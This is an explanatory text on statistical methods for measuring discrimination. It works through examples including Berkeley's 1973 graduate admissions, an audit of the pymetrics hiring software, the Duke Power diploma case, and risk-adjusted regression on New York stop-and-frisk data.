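When there are many conditioning variables, an analyst can summarise them in a single number called a propensity score. In medicine, this is a patient's estimated probability of receiving a treatment. In measuring discrimination, it is the probability of belonging to the protected group given the conditioning variables, P(A = 1 | Z). Žliobaitė describes a 2013 study in which Calders and colleagues estimated this probability with logistic regression, divided the scores into five ranges, and measured the gap within each range. They did not combine the five results, though an analyst could do so with the unexplained-gap formula.

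At the invented university the score is 0.2 for everyone applying to E and 0.8 for everyone applying to H, so the strata are the two programmes. If a third programme, F, has 400 male and 100 female applicants, its score is also 0.2, so it joins E in one stratum. Two thirds of each sex in that stratum applied to E, so differences between E and F cannot create a gap between the sexes. But the gap in the merged stratum is an average of the gaps in E and F, so it would hide a bias against women in one and against men in the other.

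Grouping scores into ranges brings back some of the imbalance that the score removes. For example, a range from 0.2 to 0.4 puts a programme with 22% women together with one that has 38%. Adding conditioning variables also pushes scores towards 0 and 1, because together the variables predict sex more accurately. A stratum with scores near 1 contains almost no men to compare the women with.

### Regression with controls

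Regression estimates the gap and the effects of the conditioning variables together. For the university, the equation is D = α + βA + γZ + error, where A is 1 for women and Z is 1 for programme H. Fitting it by least squares to the unequal records gives β = −0.075, so women's admission rate is 7.5 points lower than men's with programme held fixed. The estimate is about three times its standard error, which makes it statistically significant by the usual test. The 2-point gap in mortgage denials that Bhutta and colleagues found after adding controls is also an unexplained gap.

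The regression result matches the earlier 7.5 points partly by luck, because regression uses its own weights. When the controls are a set of strata, each stratum's weight is its number of applicants times the share who are women times the share who are men. Both programmes get a weight of 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 160, so they count equally. A programme with 990 men and 10 women would get 9.9, while one with 500 of each would get 250. These weights favour programmes where the gap can be estimated most precisely, but they also mean that a programme with few female applicants barely affects the result, however badly it treats them.

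Regression can handle a control such as a test score without dividing people into strata. The simplest version assumes that each extra point on the test changes the chance of admission by the same amount. If this assumption is wrong and men and women have different scores, part of the error can end up in β, the coefficient on gender.

### Why odds ratios change without confounding

The odds ratios from a logistic regression cause a further problem. Suppose two equally large programmes each have as many male as female applicants. One admits 80% of men and 50% of women, and the other admits 50% of men and 20% of women. Programme choice cannot explain any of the gap, because men and women apply to the two programmes in the same proportions. The difference in admission rates is 30 percentage points both within each programme and overall.

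The odds of admission are 4 for men and 1 for women in the first programme, and 1 and 0.25 in the second, so the odds ratio is 4 in both. Pooling the programmes gives admission rates of 65% for men and 35% for women, odds of 1.86 and 0.54, and a ratio of 3.45. The ratio changes because the odds of an average rate differ from the average of the odds. Men's rates of 80% and 50% average 65%, which has odds of 1.86, while their odds of 4 and 1 average 2.5.

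The change in an odds ratio after adding controls does not measure how much of a gap the controls explain. Adding programme to a logistic regression here would raise the odds ratio from 3.45 to 4, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that programme choice had been hiding some of the discrimination. In other data, the same effect could offset a real reduction from a legitimate control. It is better to use the fitted model to predict every applicant's chance of admission twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and take the difference between the two averages. For these two programmes, the difference is 30 percentage points.

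### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, proposed a measure called conditional demographic disparity as baseline evidence for European discrimination cases. Within each stratum R, it compares the protected group's share of the people who got the favourable decision, A_R, with its share of those who did not, D_R. A stratum shows disparity if D_R is greater than A_R.

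In the unequal version, women are 100 of the 580 people E admitted (17.2%) and 100 of the 420 it refused (23.8%), a difference of 0.066. In H, women are 120 of the 160 admitted (75.0%) and 680 of the 840 refused (81.0%), a difference of 0.060. Both programmes therefore show disparity. The average difference across the two equally large programmes is about 0.063, compared with 0.32 without conditioning on programme.

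Under the original definition, each stratum is tested separately, and a system fails if D_R exceeds A_R for any choice of attributes. Wachter and colleagues warn that searching through every combination of attributes would produce false alarms. If a university had 20 large programmes that all treated men and women equally, chance alone would put D_R above A_R in about half of them, and the university would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing in all 20.

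For reporting, they therefore recommend an average over the strata, with each stratum's number of applicants as its weight, a method they take from a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves. For the unequal version, this would show that women make up 46% of those admitted and 52% of those refused, after conditioning on programme. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, part of the documentation for Amazon's machine-learning software, reduces the result to one number, CDD = (1/n) Σ nᵢ × DDᵢ. Here n is the total number of people, nᵢ is the number in stratum i, and DDᵢ is D_R minus A_R for that stratum. (Amazon closed the tool that computes it to new customers in July 2026, according to AWS's *Difference in Conditional Rejection (DCR)*.)

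The size of this number is harder to interpret than a gap in admission rates. A stratum's disparity equals its gap in admission rates times s(1 − s) / [q(1 − q)], where s is the share of applicants who are women and q is the overall admission rate. The gap in E is twice the gap in H, but H admits so few people that the disparities are nearly equal.

If only 50 of E's 1,000 applicants were women and its admission rates stayed at 60% and 50%, its disparity would fall from 0.066 to 0.020. Wachter and colleagues criticise another test, which is met only when the protected group makes up most of those refused, because it gives minorities less protection. Their own measure has a milder form of the same weakness, since at the same admission rates its value is lower for a small minority, though it can still be above zero.

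Other researchers and programmers use the name for different calculations. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, divide the smaller of the two shares by the larger in each stratum, then take a weighted average. The open-source toolkit AIF360 adds up disparities over the protected groups and has no conditioning variable in its formula. *Fairness in AI* (2024) checks whether each group in each stratum gets at least as many acceptances as rejections. These are the results for the unequal version of the university:

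| Definition | Result |
|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues, stratum by stratum | Disparity in both E and H |
| AWS, weighted average of differences | 0.063 (0 means no gap) |
| Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues, weighted average of ratios | 0.83 (1 means no gap) |
| AIF360, sum over groups | 0 |
| *Fairness in AI*, acceptances against rejections | Both sexes pass in E and fail in H |

The AIF360 formula gives 0 for any two groups of equal size, because the women's disparity and the men's are the same number with opposite signs. The *Fairness in AI* definition measures how selective a programme is, so H, which admits only 20% of applicants, would fail for both sexes even under equal treatment. A reader who sees a figure for "conditional demographic disparity" therefore needs to check which formula produced it.

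### Thin strata and gaps that cancel

Every added conditioning variable divides people into smaller strata. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 possible combinations, so the university's 2,000 applicants would average about two per combination. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that if every person is unique, an analyst will find no discrimination because there is nobody to compare anyone with. Strata that contain only men or only women have no gap to measure, and leaving them out changes which people the result describes. Even a stratum with five men and five women gives only a rough estimate. If each person has a 50% chance of admission, the measured gap will typically be off by about 30 percentage points.

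Coarser strata contain more people, but those people are less alike. For rearrest data, Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues sorted people into those with no prior convictions, those with one to three, and those with more. Someone with four convictions then counts as similar to someone with twenty, and any difference between the groups within that range remains in the "unexplained" gap. Žliobaitė and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm to divide the people in the Adult data into 5 to 16 clusters with similar characteristics. They left out sex, income and the attributes most closely related to sex so that the clusters would not simply separate men from women.

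An average over strata can also hide discrimination that runs in opposite directions. Suppose E admits 60% of men and 50% of women, while H admits 20% of men and 30% of women. Women's admission rate is 10 points lower than men's in E and 10 points higher in H, yet the unexplained gap with midpoint reference rates is exactly zero and conditional demographic disparity is −0.007. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* correctly describes a value near zero as no disparity "on average", a qualifier that users could easily miss.

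Changing the weights in this example changes which sex appears worse off. Weighting by men's applications gives a 6-point gap against women, while weighting by women's applications gives a 6-point gap against men. Averaging the absolute gaps would stop opposite gaps from cancelling, but chance differences would no longer cancel either, so a fair university with many small programmes would look biased. The ratios that Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues use have this drawback because they always divide the smaller share by the larger. Wachter and colleagues suggest testing a suspected group in isolation if there was convincing reason to expect bias before anyone looked at the statistics, and using the aggregate otherwise.

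## Why can pooled and separated figures tell opposite stories?

A university's overall admission rate for women is the average of its departments' rates for women, weighted by how many women applied to each. The overall rate for men is weighted by men's applications instead. In symbols, P(D = 1 | A) = Σ P(D = 1 | A, Z = z) P(Z = z | A), where Z is the department. The pooled rates can therefore differ even if every department treats men and women alike, as at the invented university. They can also look similar when many departments treat the two sexes differently. When a pattern that holds within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined figures, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

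### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, found that Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 male applicants and 35% of the 4,321 female applicants. If it had admitted both sexes at the same overall rate, 277 more women would have got in, and chance alone could not plausibly explain a shortfall that large.

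Each department's faculty made most of the admissions decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. They excluded 16 of the 101 departments, which either had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a total shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a total shortfall of 64 men.

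Most of the missing 277 women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering. In general, the harder a department was to enter, the larger the share of women among its applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, which draws on the statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, gives the figures for the six largest departments:

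| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| **Total** | **45%** | **30%** | **2,691** | **1,835** |

More than half of the men applied to departments A or B, the two easiest to enter, but only 7% of the women did. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments and men in the other two, so the reversal is only partial.

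The University of Pennsylvania text then weights each sex's departmental admission rates by the combined number of applicants to each department, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women. But the size of the women's advantage depends heavily on the weights. Both sexes average about 30% if the weights are women's applications, while women lead by 7 points if the weights are men's applications. Nearly all of the advantage comes from department A, which received only 108 applications from women. Without it, both averages are about 33%. The figures for the six departments are strong evidence that unequal treatment within departments did not cause the raw gap, but weak evidence that departments generally preferred women.

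For the whole campus, Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's overall admission rate by its number of women applicants and added the results. They expected 1,433 women to be admitted, and Berkeley admitted 60 more, 1,493. If departments had treated the sexes alike, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about three times in a thousand. The same calculation for 1969 to 1972 gave differences of +24, −4, +25 and +7 women, all of which could easily be chance. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women applicants.

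They also warned that a campus total near zero could hide strong biases in opposite directions. To check for this, they combined five years of records for each department. Of the 94 departments with usable data, two had admitted so few women that chance was an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the number of departments examined. One admitted 16 fewer women than expected (29%) and the other 40 fewer (7%). Two other departments had admitted too few men, by 50 in total. A drive to recruit minority students was a likely cause of one of the shortfalls of women, because most of the minority students admitted were men.

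### What the Berkeley study left open

The analysis depends on the assumption that male and female applicants in each field were equally well qualified. Bickel and colleagues did not test this, citing the practical difficulties of using grades and examination scores. If the women were better qualified on average, equal admission rates would have concealed discrimination against them. Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, adjusted for differences in qualifications in a few programmes elsewhere. In four cases they found no evidence that sex affected admission, and where they found that one sex had an advantage, it was the sex with fewer applicants. They cautioned against applying these results to other universities.

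The study also did not establish why women applied where they did. Bickel and colleagues blamed earlier education, particularly in mathematics. Across 83 programmes, those that required more mathematics tended to admit a larger share of applicants. The less mathematical departments may have attracted people who lacked the preparation for other fields. For reasons that Bickel and colleagues called "a matter of debate", students in these departments also took longer to finish, which left fewer places each year. The researchers concluded that upbringing and education had "shunted" women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. This is plausible, but they inferred it without data on individual applicants' schooling.

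Bickel and colleagues said that fair admissions committees did not rule out bias elsewhere in education. The University of California, Berkeley's *Report of the Subcommittee on the Status of Academic Women* (1970) had already concluded from the small number of women in academic posts that the university was discriminating against women, consciously or not. If women apply mostly to English and men mostly to engineering, a university that funds few places in English and many in engineering also lowers women's overall admission rate, even when both committees are fair. Comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department cannot detect the effect of how places are divided between departments.

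### Four million applications to one hiring vendor

Separating the figures almost eliminated the gap at Berkeley but had the opposite effect in a large set of hiring records. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

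Pymetrics has job applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and in the study a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Employers make the final decision, but if the software does not recommend an applicant, they will probably reject that person without anyone reading the application. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) stated that it "proactively" removes bias from each algorithm, but that the mix of real applicants can strongly affect the results.

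With all positions pooled, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the usual threshold of 0.8. In an earlier analysis, researchers at pymetrics also pooled the company's applications and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's recommendation rate was less than 80% of the most recommended group's rate and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race.

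| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The corrected figures use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits false alarms from testing hundreds of positions. On average, no more than about 5% of the differences it counts as significant should be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues treat the corrected figures as their main result. They add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate. Both percentages for Black applicants are shares of the 772 positions tested, not of all 1,746.

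The 82 positions were popular. They received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all the applications that Black applicants submitted, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as the share of applicants, but it is the share of applications.)

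If Black applicants to these 82 positions had been recommended at the same rate as each position's most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The average shortfall within these positions is about 29 percentage points. Spread over all applications from Black applicants, the shortfall is more than 7 points, which is larger than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and White applicants. The two figures are not strictly comparable because White applicants were not the most recommended group in every position, but something in the other positions must have offset much of the shortfall.

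Stanford HAI illustrates how this could happen with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that this was "roughly the pattern we found". The published figures support this only in part. If the software had strongly favoured Black applicants in many jobs, White applicants would have shown adverse impact in those jobs, but after correction they did so in only four. It seems more likely that large gaps in some jobs were averaged with small gaps in many others, or that Black applicants more often applied for jobs where the software recommended most people.

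Pooling even similar jobs can hide adverse impact in individual positions. In the study, Black applicants had an impact ratio of 0.81 across computer and mathematical jobs, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after correction.

### Why the overall ratio is both 0.90 and 0.839

The study's tables give an overall impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, but dividing their pooled rate (52.5%) by that of White applicants (58.3%) gives 0.90. The lower figure is an average of the ratios for each position, which compare Black applicants with whichever group did best in that position. The same method gives White applicants a ratio of 0.962, whereas a ratio of pooled rates would be exactly 1 because they had the highest pooled rate.

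An average of ratios generally differs from a ratio of averages. Suppose two positions each have 100 Black and 100 White applicants. For the first, an algorithm recommends 30% of the Black applicants and 40% of the White applicants, a ratio of 0.75. For the second, it recommends 80% of both groups, a ratio of 1. The average of the two ratios is 0.875, but the pooled rates are 55% and 60%, a ratio of 0.92. The pooled ratio is higher because pooling gives more weight to the second position, which has more recommended applicants.

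Changing the comparison group to the best-performing one lowers the average further, because a group's ratio to it can never exceed 1. A position where Black applicants do best counts as 1, however far ahead they are, so it cannot offset a position where they do badly. Random variation also lowers the average, because the ratio always divides by the higher rate. With 30 applicants and a true recommendation rate of 50%, the observed rate is typically off by about 9 percentage points. The 0.839 therefore shouldn't be read as a Black applicant's chance of a recommendation relative to a White applicant's.

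### Limits of the hiring data

Only 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to be too low because they leave out affected people who did not report their race and positions where too few applicants reported theirs. That seems right for the number of people affected, but the rates could be too high or too low if people who report their race play the games differently from those who don't. The applicants also came from many countries. Only 16% gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none, so American law would not cover all the decisions that the study judges by an American standard.

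The study compares everyone who applied for the same position, much as the Berkeley study compared everyone who applied to the same department. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, or of how well the models predicted it. They could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well, and they did not know what employers did with the recommendations. In the United States, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Results may differ for other vendors, especially those that screen résumés.

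### Splitting by who decides or by who applies

Both studies divide the records by the unit that makes the decision. A Berkeley department chose its own students, and an employer usually fills one job at a time, so a particular committee or model produced the gap within a department or job. The pooled rate mixes many such decisions with the applicants' choices about where to apply. A Black applicant turned down for a finance job doesn't benefit when the same vendor recommends other Black applicants for warehouse work.

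Splitting the figures by a trait of the applicant, such as age or credit history, is different from splitting them by department. A single lender decides on applicants with both long and short credit histories, so its pooled approval rates already describe its own conduct. Separating the applicants by credit history tests whether that trait accounts for the gap, but not whether it justifies the gap. An organisation also has a fixed number of departments, while an analyst can combine personal traits in so many ways that some combinations will reverse almost any gap.

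*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) presents a program that searches for such subgroups. In an American medical survey, 37% of men and 45% of other respondents often felt nervous. Among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had advised them to exercise, 47% of men and 43% of others did. The reversal may interest a doctor, but it is no reason to distrust the overall comparison.

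It is not always obvious whether decisions should be grouped by position or by model. The 1,746 positions in the hiring study used only 555 models, and 42 of those models served more than one employer. A model gives the same person the same score wherever it is used, so two positions that share a model can have different impact ratios simply because different people applied. An employer needs the figures for its own position, but an auditor checking whether the software is at fault would do better to compare applicants model by model.

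We cannot tell from the counts alone which split is right. When the invented university treats men and women equally within each programme, it still admits 52% of men and 28% of women. If applicants choose their own programmes, the comparison within programmes shows how the committees treated them. But suppose people apply to the university as a whole, and an official sends most of the men to the easier programme and most of the women to the harder one. The table would be identical, but the university would be responsible for the whole 24-point gap, and splitting by programme would hide it.

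To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to know how people came to be in each programme, which admission counts don't record. Users of Blau and Fariha's program need the same kind of knowledge, because they must supply a diagram of which variables affect which others before it can search for causes. In hiring, a recruiter might steer Black applicants away from finance jobs and towards warehouse jobs for which the software recommends nearly everyone. The ratios within each job could then look fair, and the pooled rate for Black applicants would go up.

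## Which characteristics may an analyst hold fixed?

Whether an analyst should hold a university programme fixed depends on whether applicants chose it or an official assigned them to it. Other conditioning variables raise similar problems, because the meaning of a conditional measure depends on how the variable relates to group membership and to the decision.

### Confounders, steps and proxies

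In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one thing influences another. A confounder influences both group membership and the decision:

disability ← age → loan approval

Older people are more likely to have a disability and tend to have long credit histories. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from younger people, 100 of them disabled, and 1,000 from older people, 400 of them disabled. It approves 50% of younger applicants without a disability and 40% of those with one. For older applicants, the rates are 80% and 70%. Overall, the lender approves 62% of applicants without a disability and 64% of disabled applicants, even though the approval rate for disabled applicants is 10 points lower in each age group.

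Leaving age out of this comparison causes omitted-variable bias, the distortion that results from not holding fixed a relevant factor that differs between groups. Here the bias hides a disadvantage, but it can also create the appearance of one. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of loan officers who consider applicants' payment history. If payment history differs by race and the researchers' data leave it out, a regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. They call this bias "the rule rather than the exception", because nobody can record everything a decision-maker sees.

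Strictly speaking, race and sex have few confounders, since almost nothing in an applicant's file could have influenced them. Payment history, for example, comes after race. Researchers therefore use "omitted-variable bias" loosely to mean leaving out any legitimate factor, and much of the argument is about which factors are legitimate.

Many of the variables in a file are steps on the path from group to decision:

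race → diploma → promotion

Race here includes everything that comes with it, such as segregated schools. Holding the diploma fixed removes whatever part of the racial gap is due to differences in who has one. This helps show whether managers treat equally educated employees alike, but it is a mistake if the complaint is about the diploma requirement itself. The legal scholar Ian Ayres called this mistake included-variable bias, the distortion caused by holding fixed a factor that itself carries the unjustified disadvantage.

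A proxy goes together with group membership, whether or not either influences the other, which the dash shows here:

race — neighbourhood → insurance premium

Ritov and colleagues describe how, for decades, American car insurers charged more in mainly minority neighbourhoods. Insurers cited a higher risk of accidents there, while consumer advocates suspected them of getting around laws against pricing by race. If premiums depend on postcode, an analyst who compares Black and White drivers in the same postcode will find no gap, whichever side is right. The same problem arises with redlining, where, as Jung and colleagues point out, controlling for the borrower's neighbourhood would conceal the mechanism that lenders used to discriminate.

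Holding a proxy fixed hides a gap only if the decision-maker acts on the proxy or on something closely tied to it. Suppose an employer interviews by telephone and rejects people with high voices. Men and women with the same pitch are then equally likely to be rejected, so holding pitch fixed removes the gap between the sexes. If the employer instead rejects women because they are women, the gap remains among people with the same pitch, although there will be few men and women to compare, so the estimate will be rough. Leaving pitch out is right in both cases, because pitch has nothing to do with most jobs.

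Postcodes are harder to deal with because in a segregated city they reveal race, but they may also contain real information about accidents or theft. An analyst therefore risks included-variable bias by controlling for them and omitted-variable bias by leaving them out. Ayres proposed including such variables but capping their coefficients at the level their legitimate relevance could justify. Jung and colleagues note that it is difficult to work out and defend a separate cap for every variable.

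### The diploma rule at Duke Power

In 1955 the Duke Power Company, an electricity firm, began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which made far fewer Black employees eligible. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the requirement had little relation to job performance and was unlawful, even though the Court had no evidence that the company intended to discriminate. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* quotes the Court's statement that good intent does not excuse practices that act as "built-in headwinds" for minorities and do not measure ability to do the job.

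Ayres considered testing Duke Power for discrimination with a regression that controlled for diplomas. This control would shrink the racial gap, because Duke Power's rule excluded people without diplomas, who were more often Black. A small gap in this regression would therefore not be evidence against the claim that the rule excluded Black workers.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, the latest version of their study, turn this point into a simple model. Half the employees are Black and half are White, and half of all employees have diplomas. Nobody without a diploma can get a promotion. Anyone with a diploma gets one with a probability that rises from 0 for the newest employee to 1 for the longest-serving, and length of service is unrelated to race or education. With invented diploma rates of 70% and 30%, the results are:

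| | White employees | Black employees |
|---|---|---|
| Have a diploma | 70% | 30% |
| Promoted, among those with a diploma | 50% | 50% |
| Promoted, overall | 35% | 15% |

The average gap is 20 points if the analyst holds only length of service fixed, and zero if the analyst also holds the diploma fixed. In general, the first gap is half the correlation between race and having a diploma (−0.4 here). Both results are correct. The zero gap shows that managers did not use race when choosing among eligible employees, which is relevant to what American law calls disparate treatment. The 20-point gap shows the harm that the rule did to Black employees. This is relevant to disparate impact, a doctrine that forbids some policies that harm a group without adequate justification, whatever the intent behind them.

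Leaving the diploma out completely makes sense only because the Court found that it had so little to do with the work. Jung and colleagues concede that even at Duke Power a diploma probably predicted performance a little, as nearly every fact about a person does. An analyst who can only control for the diploma or leave it out must excuse either every difference it produces or none of them. Jung and colleagues designed a method that excuses a difference only as far as the characteristic predicts the outcome the decision is meant to achieve.

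### Two million police stops in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. American police may stop and question someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, and may frisk the person, patting down their outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. After each stop, officers recorded on a form the time, place and suspected crime, the person's age, sex and race, and the reasons for the stop, such as "furtive movements" or a "suspicious bulge".

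Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were therefore about 1.7 times as high for both minority groups as for White people. Jung and colleagues then ran a "kitchen-sink" regression, which controlled for everything on the form that officers knew before the frisk except eye and hair colour, which are obvious proxies for race. The odds ratio fell to about 1.2. A federal court heard similar evidence before ruling in 2013 that the department's stops were unconstitutional.

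Several items on the form, including "furtive movements", were correlated with race but were poor predictors of whether someone had a weapon. Suppose officers stop 100 White and 100 Black people, each with a 2% chance of having a weapon, and record furtive movements for 20 of the White people and 50 of the Black people. They frisk 80% of the people with that label and 30% of the others, so they frisk 40% of the White people and 55% of the Black people. This gap disappears after controlling for the label. But the label gives officers no good reason to frisk anyone, because everyone has the same chance of having a weapon. Controlling for that chance instead leaves the full 15-point gap. "Furtive movements" is also an officer's judgement, which could depend on the person's race.

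Risk-adjusted regression replaces the long list of controls with a single number, the estimated risk. It has three steps.

The first is to estimate, for each person stopped, the probability that a frisk would find a weapon. Jung and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on people whom officers frisked in 2008 and 2009, then used it to predict the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, frisked or not. The model can use every recorded characteristic, including race, and will give little weight to those that do not predict weapons. Jung and colleagues include group membership because leaving it out can make the predictions wrong. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that omits sex would overstate women's risk of reoffending.

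The second step is a logistic regression of the decision on group membership and estimated risk alone:

log odds of a frisk = θ × A + g(r)

Here A is 1 for the minority group and 0 for White people, r is the estimated risk, and e raised to θ is the odds ratio between people of equal risk. The function g describes how officers respond to risk. Jung and colleagues modeled g as a straight line in the log odds of risk, as ten separate risk bands and as a smooth curve, and found similar results each time.

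The third step tests how far errors in the estimated risks could change the result. Before that test, these were the odds of a frisk relative to White people:

| Held fixed | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

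The risk-adjusted gap is larger than the raw gap because the White people officers stopped were more likely to have a weapon. The average estimated risk was 2.7% for White people, 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. If officers had frisked according to risk, they would have frisked White people most often.

Some of the rise from 1.7 to 2 could occur because adding a control can change an odds ratio even when the control explains none of the gap. The effect is probably small, since officers paid little attention to risk and frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. The latest version of the study avoids the problem by measuring gaps in percentage points.

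The regression covers only people whom officers had stopped, and it can't show whether they should have stopped them. The lower risk among Black and Hispanic people suggests that officers stopped them on less evidence, but Jung and colleagues consider the lower risk weak support for that conclusion by itself. Coviello and Persico (2013), in *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program*, judged the stops by how productive they were, a form of outcome test, and concluded that officers were not biased against African Americans. Their result concerns whom officers stopped, so it does not contradict the frisk gap.

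### How wrong would the risk estimates have to be?

Nobody knows the true risks in the real records, so Jung and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic stops with known risks. They drew 10 million people from the police data and used models without race to set each person's chances of having a weapon and of being frisked. The simulated officers therefore ignore race but respond to the wrong signs. Among people of equal risk, the true odds ratio for being frisked was 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. In a sample of 100,000 stops, the kitchen-sink regression showed almost no gap, while risk-adjusted regression nearly matched the true values.

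The latest version of the study repeats the exercise with 100 synthetic datasets and a simpler regression that does not quite match how the officers decide. The estimates are still close to the truth, sometimes slightly too high and sometimes too low. These checks show that the method works when the records contain nearly everything that matters, but not whether it works when officers know something that isn't on the forms.

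Officers may well frisk some people because they give suspicious answers. If so, frisked people will be riskier than others with the same recorded characteristics, and a model trained only on frisked people will overstate the risk of everyone else. If such unrecorded signs of danger were also more common among Black people, they could explain some of the gap.

To measure how serious this might be, Jung and colleagues supposed in the 2019 version that officers saw one yes-or-no fact that they did not record. This fact could multiply the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon by up to three each, and it could be common in one racial group and rare in another. Jung and colleagues searched these possibilities for the smallest and largest racial gaps. Even in the case most favourable to the police, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than White people of equal risk,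 whether or not the analysis adjusted for location.

They chose the limit of three by deleting 20 items about the circumstances of each stop from the synthetic data and trying to recover the known gaps. With a limit of three, the resulting ranges easily included the true values. Deleting the items barely changed the estimates, because a hidden factor has little effect unless it is fairly common and related to race, frisks and weapons. Some of the deleted items, like furtive movements, were only weakly related to weapons, and others, like a suspicious object, were informative but rare. This makes three a reasonable limit, though an officer's unrecorded impressions could matter more than the items on the form.

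In the latest version, the analyst chooses only one number, the average distance between the estimated and true risks. A program then computes the smallest and largest gaps possible across all sets of true risks within that distance. It excludes sets that would give the frisked members of any group the wrong average risk, since the data include how often frisks found weapons. Jung and colleagues use an average error of 0.7 percentage points to represent severe hidden information, which is large compared with the average risk of 1.7%.

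They also split the city's 76 police precincts into three groups by the racial make-up of the people stopped. The estimated gaps were similar in all three. But in the precincts where at least 97% of those stopped were not White, an average error of 0.7 points could mean that the true gap runs in the opposite direction or is about ten times as large as the estimate. The citywide finding is therefore more secure than those for particular areas.

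### When risk is the wrong thing to hold fixed

Risk-adjusted regression depends on people agreeing about what a decision is for. Frisks suit it unusually well because the law allows them only to protect officers from weapons. But officers don't have to frisk everyone they legally can, and a police chief might argue that frisking low-risk people deters crime in dangerous areas. Jung and colleagues also adjusted for location to allow for this. They warn, however, that controlling for anything beyond risk can reintroduce included-variable bias. If the department frisked more freely in some precincts because Black people lived there, comparing people within precincts would hide that discrimination.

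University admissions would be a much harder case, because people disagree about whether a university should pick the students who will get the best grades, do the best research or benefit most from a place. An analyst who defined merit as first-year grades would count a preference for promising researchers as unjustified whenever it changed the balance between groups. The analyst's choice of outcome would then settle much of the dispute before the analysis began. The outcome also has to be recorded accurately, which is hard in itself.

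The method can also miss decisions that many people would call discriminatory. Because the risk model may include race, an officer who gave race exactly the weight that the statistics supported would frisk people of equal estimated risk equally often, and the method would show no gap. This makes it unsuitable for detecting disparate treatment. This flaw seems to matter little in New York, where Jung and colleagues found that leaving race out of the model hardly changed the estimated risks.

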